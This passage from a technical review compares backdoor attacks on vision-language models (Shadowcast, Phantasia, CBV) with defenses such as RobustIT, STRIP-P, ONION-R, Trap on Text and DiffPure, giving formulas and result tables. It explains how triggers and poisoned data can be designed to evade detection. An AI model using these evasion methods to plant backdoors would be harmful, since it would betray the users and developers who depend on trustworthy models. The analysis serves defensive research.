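Like RobustIT, the method that Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* compares each picture with an altered copy, but they assume nearly the opposite about backdoors. In their view, a triggered answer is suspicious because it stays the same when the picture changes. They penalize differences between the model's internal features for the two versions, as RobustIT does, but also penalize the model for predicting the same words for both. A third term keeps the model from becoming overconfident.

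In the experiments, 5% of the training data was poisoned. With only the penalty on features, a patch backdoor in OpenFlamingo still worked 65.6% of the time, down from 98.1%. The full method reduced this to 48.7%. Six attacks on Otter still succeeded between 33% and 60% of the time on COCO. Training required about twice as much computation, and CIDEr for OpenFlamingo trained on clean data fell from 98.9 to 89.4.

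The kind of alteration may explain why the feature penalty was so much less effective here than in RobustIT. Fang and colleagues cover, scramble or replace a random area of 1% to 5% of the picture. That area usually misses a small trigger patch, so the patch is the same in both copies and the penalty doesn't train the model to ignore it. A horizontal flip always moves a patch in a corner. The higher poison rate and the different models could also account for part of the gap.

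### Triggers that survive a flip

RobustIT's first part can discourage only triggers that the alterations change. They hardly change Rong and colleagues' black square at the center of the picture, because a horizontal flip leaves it in place and mild color jitter leaves it nearly black. The adapter's signal for the square would be almost the same in both copies, so the penalty would be close to zero. The mask might still weaken this backdoor, but Xun and colleagues tested only a corner patch.

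Of the triggers tested in the RobustIT paper, the wave pattern comes closest to surviving flipping, since mirrored stripes keep their spacing. RobustIT reduced the attack's success rate to 0.0% on Flickr30k, but the attack had worked only 26.7% of the time without a defense. The paper doesn't test the two parts of the defense separately on this attack, so the mask may be responsible for the reduction.

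Other experiments contradict the assumption that backdoors are fragile. The CleanSight paper, which proposes a test-time defense that checks attention, tested backdoored LLaVA-1.5 models on flipped, shrunk and rotated pictures. Depending on the trigger, the attacks still succeeded 31% to 97% of the time on COCO and 83% to 100% on the question-answering set VQAv2. Half of the training examples were poisoned, which probably produced sturdier backdoors than 1% would. The experiments also changed pictures at test time, whereas RobustIT adds a penalty during training. But they show that a model can learn a backdoor that still works after the kinds of change RobustIT relies on.

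Attackers can also design triggers to withstand flips and color changes. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025) studied backdoors that have to work on test data unlike the training data. The RobustIT tests include no trigger designed to withstand flips or color changes, and none based on a picture's meaning, the kind of manipulation studied in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025). If the trigger were a particular kind of object, flipping and slightly recoloring the picture would not remove it.

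Xun and colleagues report no adaptive attack either. PSR was tested under harder conditions, against an attacker who controlled the training run and simulated the repair while planting the backdoor. Attack success after the repair was still at most 2.94%. Liu and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both cite RobustIT, but neither reran it, so the evidence for it comes only from one paper's caption tests on one small model.

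### Poison without a trigger

All seven attacks use a trigger, so the results don't cover clean-label poison such as Shadowcast. There is little reason to expect the mask to help against such poison, because a poisoned image of a fuel light resembles an ordinary engine light to the encoder and shouldn't produce unusually strong activations.

The consistency loss could even help the attack. If the feature collision survives flipping and recoloring, as it largely survived random cropping, the adapter already gives similar outputs for the original and the altered copy, and the penalty changes little. If the alteration breaks the collision, the original has the features of an engine light and the copy has those of a fuel light. The penalty then trains the adapter to represent the two lights alike, which is the confusion the attacker wants. This is an inference from the formula, and measuring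 the strength of the effect would require a training run.

A later method, *BYORn*, regularizes the answers instead of the features. During training, it replaces answers that a pretrained model rates as implausible, given the picture and the question, with answers the model generates itself. This breaks the link between a trigger and a false answer even when the trigger isn't fragile, and the paper reports that the method withstands adaptive attacks.

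RobustIT might also help against Shadowcast, although the poisoned texts correctly describe their pictures. A model that uses the attacked encoder might rate a text about low fuel as implausible for a picture with an engine light's features. If the model wrote "check-engine light" instead, the example would reinforce the correct association. However, the VDC filter relies on a similar check and missed most of the Shadowcast poison.

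## Backdoors without a fixed output or visible mismatch: Phantasia and CBV

Every poisoned example in the tests of BYE and TCAP had the same false answer, "Backdoor Attack!", which fitted neither the picture nor the question. Attackers don't have to leave such clues. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) plants a backdoor whose false answers change with the picture, and *CBV* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) plants one using training pictures whose text is correct.

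### Two defenses borrowed from other models

Tran and Nguyen first tested how well existing backdoors hide. They adapted two defenses that check a finished model's answers, one from image classifiers and one from text models. Both use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is for a language model. For a text of N tokens,

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(sᵢ | s₁ … sᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 50 means that the language model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 50 equally likely tokens.

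STRIP-P, adapted from the image defense STRIP, blends the suspect picture in equal parts with each of five other pictures. It prompts the model with the same question about each blend and computes each answer's perplexity. The answers should change with the blend if the picture is clean, but stay the same if a trigger controls the output. Tran and Nguyen describe the warning sign as low variance among the five perplexities, which would detect answers that don't change. But their algorithm returns the mean, which detects unusual wording whether or not the answers change.

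ONION-R, adapted from the text defense ONION, looks for words that don't belong in an answer. Each word i gets the score

Fᵢ = PPL(s) − PPL(s without word i),

which is positive if the sentence reads more naturally without that word. The original ONION struggled with inserted phrases of several words, probably because deleting one strange word leaves the others in place. ONION-R deletes the word with the highest score, recalculates, and repeats. It stops when the perplexity is at most 100 or all the scores have the same sign. It also deletes any words left between the first and last ones it removed.

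### Four earlier attacks

| Attack | False output | Defense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM | A fixed phrase inside a caption | ONION-R | Attack success 98.2% → 1.8% |
| VLOOD | A fixed phrase inside a caption | ONION-R | Attack success 93.2% → 2.9% |
| AnyDoor | A fixed sentence | STRIP-P | "Nearly all" triggered pictures detected |
| Shadowcast | A false description | STRIP-P | "Nearly all" poisoned pictures detected |

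Tran and Nguyen conclude that researchers had substantially overestimated the stealth of these attacks. The ONION-R results support this conclusion for attacks that insert an odd phrase, such as "bad model with backdoor injection", into an ordinary caption. The STRIP-P results are harder to judge because the paper shows them only as histograms, with no detection or false-alarm rates. The paper also doesn't report how much ONION-R harms ordinary captions from the TrojVLM and VLOOD models.

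The Shadowcast result may not apply to the original attack, which has no trigger. Tran and Nguyen classify Shadowcast as a backdoor with a noise trigger and don't explain which images they counted as poisoned.

They tested each defense on only two attacks, and each would probably work less well on the attacks used to test the other. AnyDoor's sentence, "This is a bomb", is normal English, so ONION-R might leave it alone. TrojVLM's captions still describe the picture around the inserted phrase, so they would change with each blend STRIP-P makes.

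### What a fixed answer reveals

Suppose a backdoored model gives the same answer y† to every picture with the trigger. Any score f calculated from the answer's text is then f(y†) for all five blends, so its variance is zero. The defender can detect this without knowing the trigger or the false answer, because a clean model's answers would vary. A fixed answer is also easy to find in the training data by counting repeated answers. With 10% poison, "Backdoor Attack!" appears about 620 times among the 6,218 ScienceQA examples.

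Phantasia instead makes the model answer a hidden question q_t chosen by the attacker. For a picture x with trigger τ and a user's question q,

M(x + τ, q) ≈ M(x, q_t).

The answer now depends on x, so it varies between pictures much as a clean model's answers do. It also reads naturally because it is a reasonable answer to q_t.

In the main tests, the hidden question asked for an advertising slogan when the user wanted a caption, and for the most prominent colors when the user asked something else. In the examples of blended pictures in the supplement to *Phantasia*, AnyDoor produced "This is a bomb" for all ten blends. The Phantasia model produced different slogans, such as "unleash your inner pirate with a red hat and a mustache", and in one case an ordinary caption.

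### Phantasia against the same defenses

The table gives results when no defense was applied. Attack success measures how similar the model's output is to a reference answer to the hidden question. For captions, a language model also judged whether the output served the attacker's aim. Clean performance is BLEU-4 for captions and a standard accuracy score for questions.

| Model and dataset | Attack success | Followed the attacker's aim | Clean performance |
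|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, Flickr8k captions | 20.42% | 100% | 26.60 |
| BLIP, Flickr30k captions | 12.95% | 100% | 17.39 |
| BLIP, VQAv2 questions | 55.18% | – | 59.68 |
| BLIP, OK-VQA questions | 73.07% | – | 34.45 |
| LLaVA, Flickr8k captions | 14.01% | 100% | 28.02 |
| LLaVA, OK-VQA questions | 43.12% | – | 35.52 |

Attack success for captions is low mainly because of how it is measured. Many different slogans suit the same scene, so a successful output can have little in common with the reference. The clean scores are similar to or better than those of the other backdoored models in the paper. But Tran and Nguyen include no model trained without poison, so their results don't show how much the attack reduces ordinary performance.

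ONION-R removed no words from Phantasia's outputs. Attack success stayed at 20.42% for captions and 55.18% for questions. The paper labels the 55.18% result OK-VQA, but it matches the main result for VQAv2.

STRIP-P reliably detected the attack when the answer to the hidden question differed in form from what the user had asked for, such as "A house" in place of a caption, or a full sentence in place of a short answer. It failed when the forms matched. The paper again gives no detection rates.

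STRIP-P probably detected answers such as "A house" by their unusual length or wording. These answers change with the picture, so it can't have detected them by their staying the same. This suggests that the experiment used mean perplexity, as in the algorithm. The test may therefore show more about recognizing answers in the wrong format than about blending pictures.

Tran and Nguyen designed Phantasia with these two defenses in mind and chose hidden questions to avoid detection by STRIP-P. This makes it an adaptive attack, although its training doesn't directly minimize either defense's score. It is not an adaptive attack on BYE or TCAP. In the supplement, Tran and Nguyen claim that Phantasia evades attention-based defenses, but they support this with attention maps for one example, in which the model attends to a surfer, a board and the waves. BYE might well miss such a backdoor, since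 attention stays on ordinary objects. TCAP could still detect a change because it measures how much attention goes to the instructions. Tran and Nguyen didn't test either filter.

The threat also differs from poisoned training data because the attacker in Phantasia is a model provider who controls the whole training run and uses as many triggered examples as clean ones. However, a baseline that simply trained on clean and triggered examples reached 72.66% on OK-VQA, almost the same as Phantasia's 73.07%, so someone who only supplies data might also be able to plant this kind of backdoor. The experiments don't show whether a poison rate of a few percent would be enough.

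### Changing the question instead of the picture

Phantasia's answers fit the picture but often don't fit the question. In the paper's examples, the model names a color when asked about a cat's breed or the city in a photograph. A defense that checks whether an answer suits both the picture and the question, as *BYORn* does during training, should therefore have a mismatch to detect. The mismatch would be harder to detect if the hidden question were close to the real one. Tran and Nguyen describe a driving system that identifies the second-closest object when asked for the closest, but they don't test this case.

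Another approach is to keep the picture and change the question, because Phantasia should go on answering the same hidden question. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, developed such a test, called Trap on Text. It replaces every token of the user's question with a random one and compares the two answers. It blocks the query if the answers share a long enough phrase and the model's confidence has hardly changed, measured by

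|H(a) − H(ã)| < c,

where H(a) and H(ã) are the average entropies of the model's token predictions for the original and scrambled questions, and c is a threshold.

When the false answer was a fixed refusal, Trap on Text reduced attack success from at least 91% to at most 0.3% without lowering accuracy in all eight tests, which covered two models, two question-answering datasets, and patch and blended triggers. When the attacker used several paraphrases of the refusal, the defense reduced attack success from 97.67% to 3.78% for the patch trigger and from 99.31% to 4.54% for the blended trigger. Varying the wording therefore helped the attacker only a little, but the paraphrases all had the same meaning, unlike Phantasia's answers.

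No one appears to have tested Trap on Text against Phantasia. It might miss one-word answers such as "yellow", which are too short to contain a repeated phrase. In captioning, it might also raise false alarms, because a clean model could still describe the picture when the prompt is scrambled.

### CBV: poisoned pictures with true captions

CBV instead removes the mismatch from the training data. Its trigger is a faint pattern added to a whole picture. When a picture of a person contains the trigger, the attacker wants the model to write "dog". To poison the training pictures, a diffusion model repaints their most important area so that CLIP represents them more like a triggered picture. The poisoned pictures don't contain the trigger, and they still look natural and match their original captions.

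Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data. They counted an attack as successful if the target word appeared in the output. The arrows compare training on clean data with training on poisoned data.

| Model | Attack success, captions | CIDEr | Attack success, questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.77% | 131.20 → 121.08 | 84.89% | 78.21 → 74.86 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 83.83% | 119.61 → 112.16 | 85.87% | 77.11 → 75.04 |
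| Qwen2.5-VL | 84.12% | 140.33 → 136.67 | 83.58% | 80.31 → 79.36 |
| InstructBLIP | 87.71% | 132.43 → 131.31 | 85.55% | 79.82 → 76.85 |

Five older clean-label attacks, designed for image or video classifiers, succeeded at most 14.58% of the time. CBV reduced ordinary performance, most clearly for LLaVA-1.5's captions, but a developer would notice a drop of this size only by comparing the model with one trained on clean data.

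The paper counts Shadowcast as an attack with altered text, although Shadowcast's texts correctly describe the pictures. Shadowcast's attacker writes new descriptions, whereas CBV's attacker leaves the existing captions unchanged, so a filter that reads only the text can't find anything wrong with CBV's examples.

### Which defenses CBV faced

| Defense | Method | Result against CBV |
|---|---|---|
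| Fine-pruning | Removes neurons from the finished model | Attack unaffected with 10% removed, while clean performance began to fall |
| TIJO | Tries to reconstruct the trigger | Detected about 30% of backdoors |
| STRIP | Measures how outputs vary when the input changes | Clean and poisoned results largely overlapped |
| Neural Cleanse | Calculates an anomaly score | Scores stayed well below the usual alarm level |

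Guo and colleagues tested too few kinds of defense to support their conclusion that even the best current defense fails against CBV. They didn't try any image purification, not even JPEG compression, or any filter for the training data, such as TraceGuard.

Guo and colleagues attribute TIJO's low detection rate to the complexity of CBV's trigger, but they don't report how often TIJO detects a simple patch in the same models. They could have made this comparison with their patch version of CBV, which succeeded about 78% of the time.

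STRIP may fail more because of CBV's output than because of its clean labels. CBV changes the person in a caption to a dog but keeps much of the rest, so a triggered caption still depends on the picture. Tran and Nguyen deliberately used this property to avoid STRIP-P, but CBV seems to have it by accident, since its attacker only wanted to replace one object with another. Guo and colleagues designed the poison to look natural to people and didn't optimize it against any of the four defenses, so their results don't show how well a version adapted to those defenses would do.

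### Can a denoiser remove what a diffusion model painted?

An ordinary denoising step makes a picture more probable by following ∇ log p(x). CBV adds a second push, so that each step follows roughly

∇ log p(x) + λ∇S(x),

where S measures CLIP similarity to the triggered picture and its text, and λ sets the strength of the push. After adding noise, DiffPure follows only the first term. That term doesn't reverse a change that already looks like part of an ordinary picture. It also doesn't restore a detail that depended on the second term once the noise has destroyed it. What survives should therefore depend mostly on the size and shape of the change.

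CBV's changes are large. Guo and colleagues report a signal-to-noise ratio of about 23.8 decibels for the poisoned pictures, which corresponds to a typical change of

255 / 10^(23.8/20) ≈ 16 gray levels

over the whole picture. Shadowcast never changes a pixel value by more than 8. If the repainted area covers a third of the picture, the typical change inside it is nearly 30 gray levels. Broad changes of that size could survive a moderate amount of noise.

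The closest experiment is in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models* (2024), whose steering method CBV builds on. It uses altered images to attack models that are already trained, instead of poisoning their training data. The table shows how often LLaVA described the attacker's chosen object.

| How the attack made the pictures | No defense | After DiffPure |
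|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes without a diffusion model (SIA-CWA) | 89.5% | 4.0% |
| Diffusion model with added fine noise (AdvDiffuser) | 27.4% | 3.4% |
| Diffusion model steered toward the target (AdvDiffVLM) | 91.2% | 18.0% |

DiffPure stopped most of the attacks, including those made with a diffusion model. The steered pictures survived more often than the others, but AdvDiffuser's result suggests that making an attack with a diffusion model isn't enough for it to survive purification. The paper attributes AdvDiffuser's weakness before purification partly to its fragile, fine-grained noise, much of which the diffusion model removes while generating the picture. None of these attacks was optimized to survive DiffPure.

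These results make purification worth testing on CBV's training data, but an 18% survival rate wouldn't imply an 18% attack success rate, because a poisoned picture could lose some of its effect and still help the model learn the backdoor. CBV also needs less poison than the main tests used, succeeding about 60% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 at a 2% poison rate. If purification made half the poison harmless at a 5% rate, the remaining 2.5% might still be enough for a success rate above 60%.

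A defender could also purify the pictures that users send to the finished model. DiffPure might remove the trigger from those pictures more easily than it removes the changes in the training data, because the trigger is an added perturbation, while a diffusion model generated the training changes. But DiffPure doesn't remove every pattern that covers a whole picture. When Rong and colleagues applied it to pictures with a blended trigger, attack success on ScienceQA with LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 99.70% to 77.24%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 89.89% to 82.85%.
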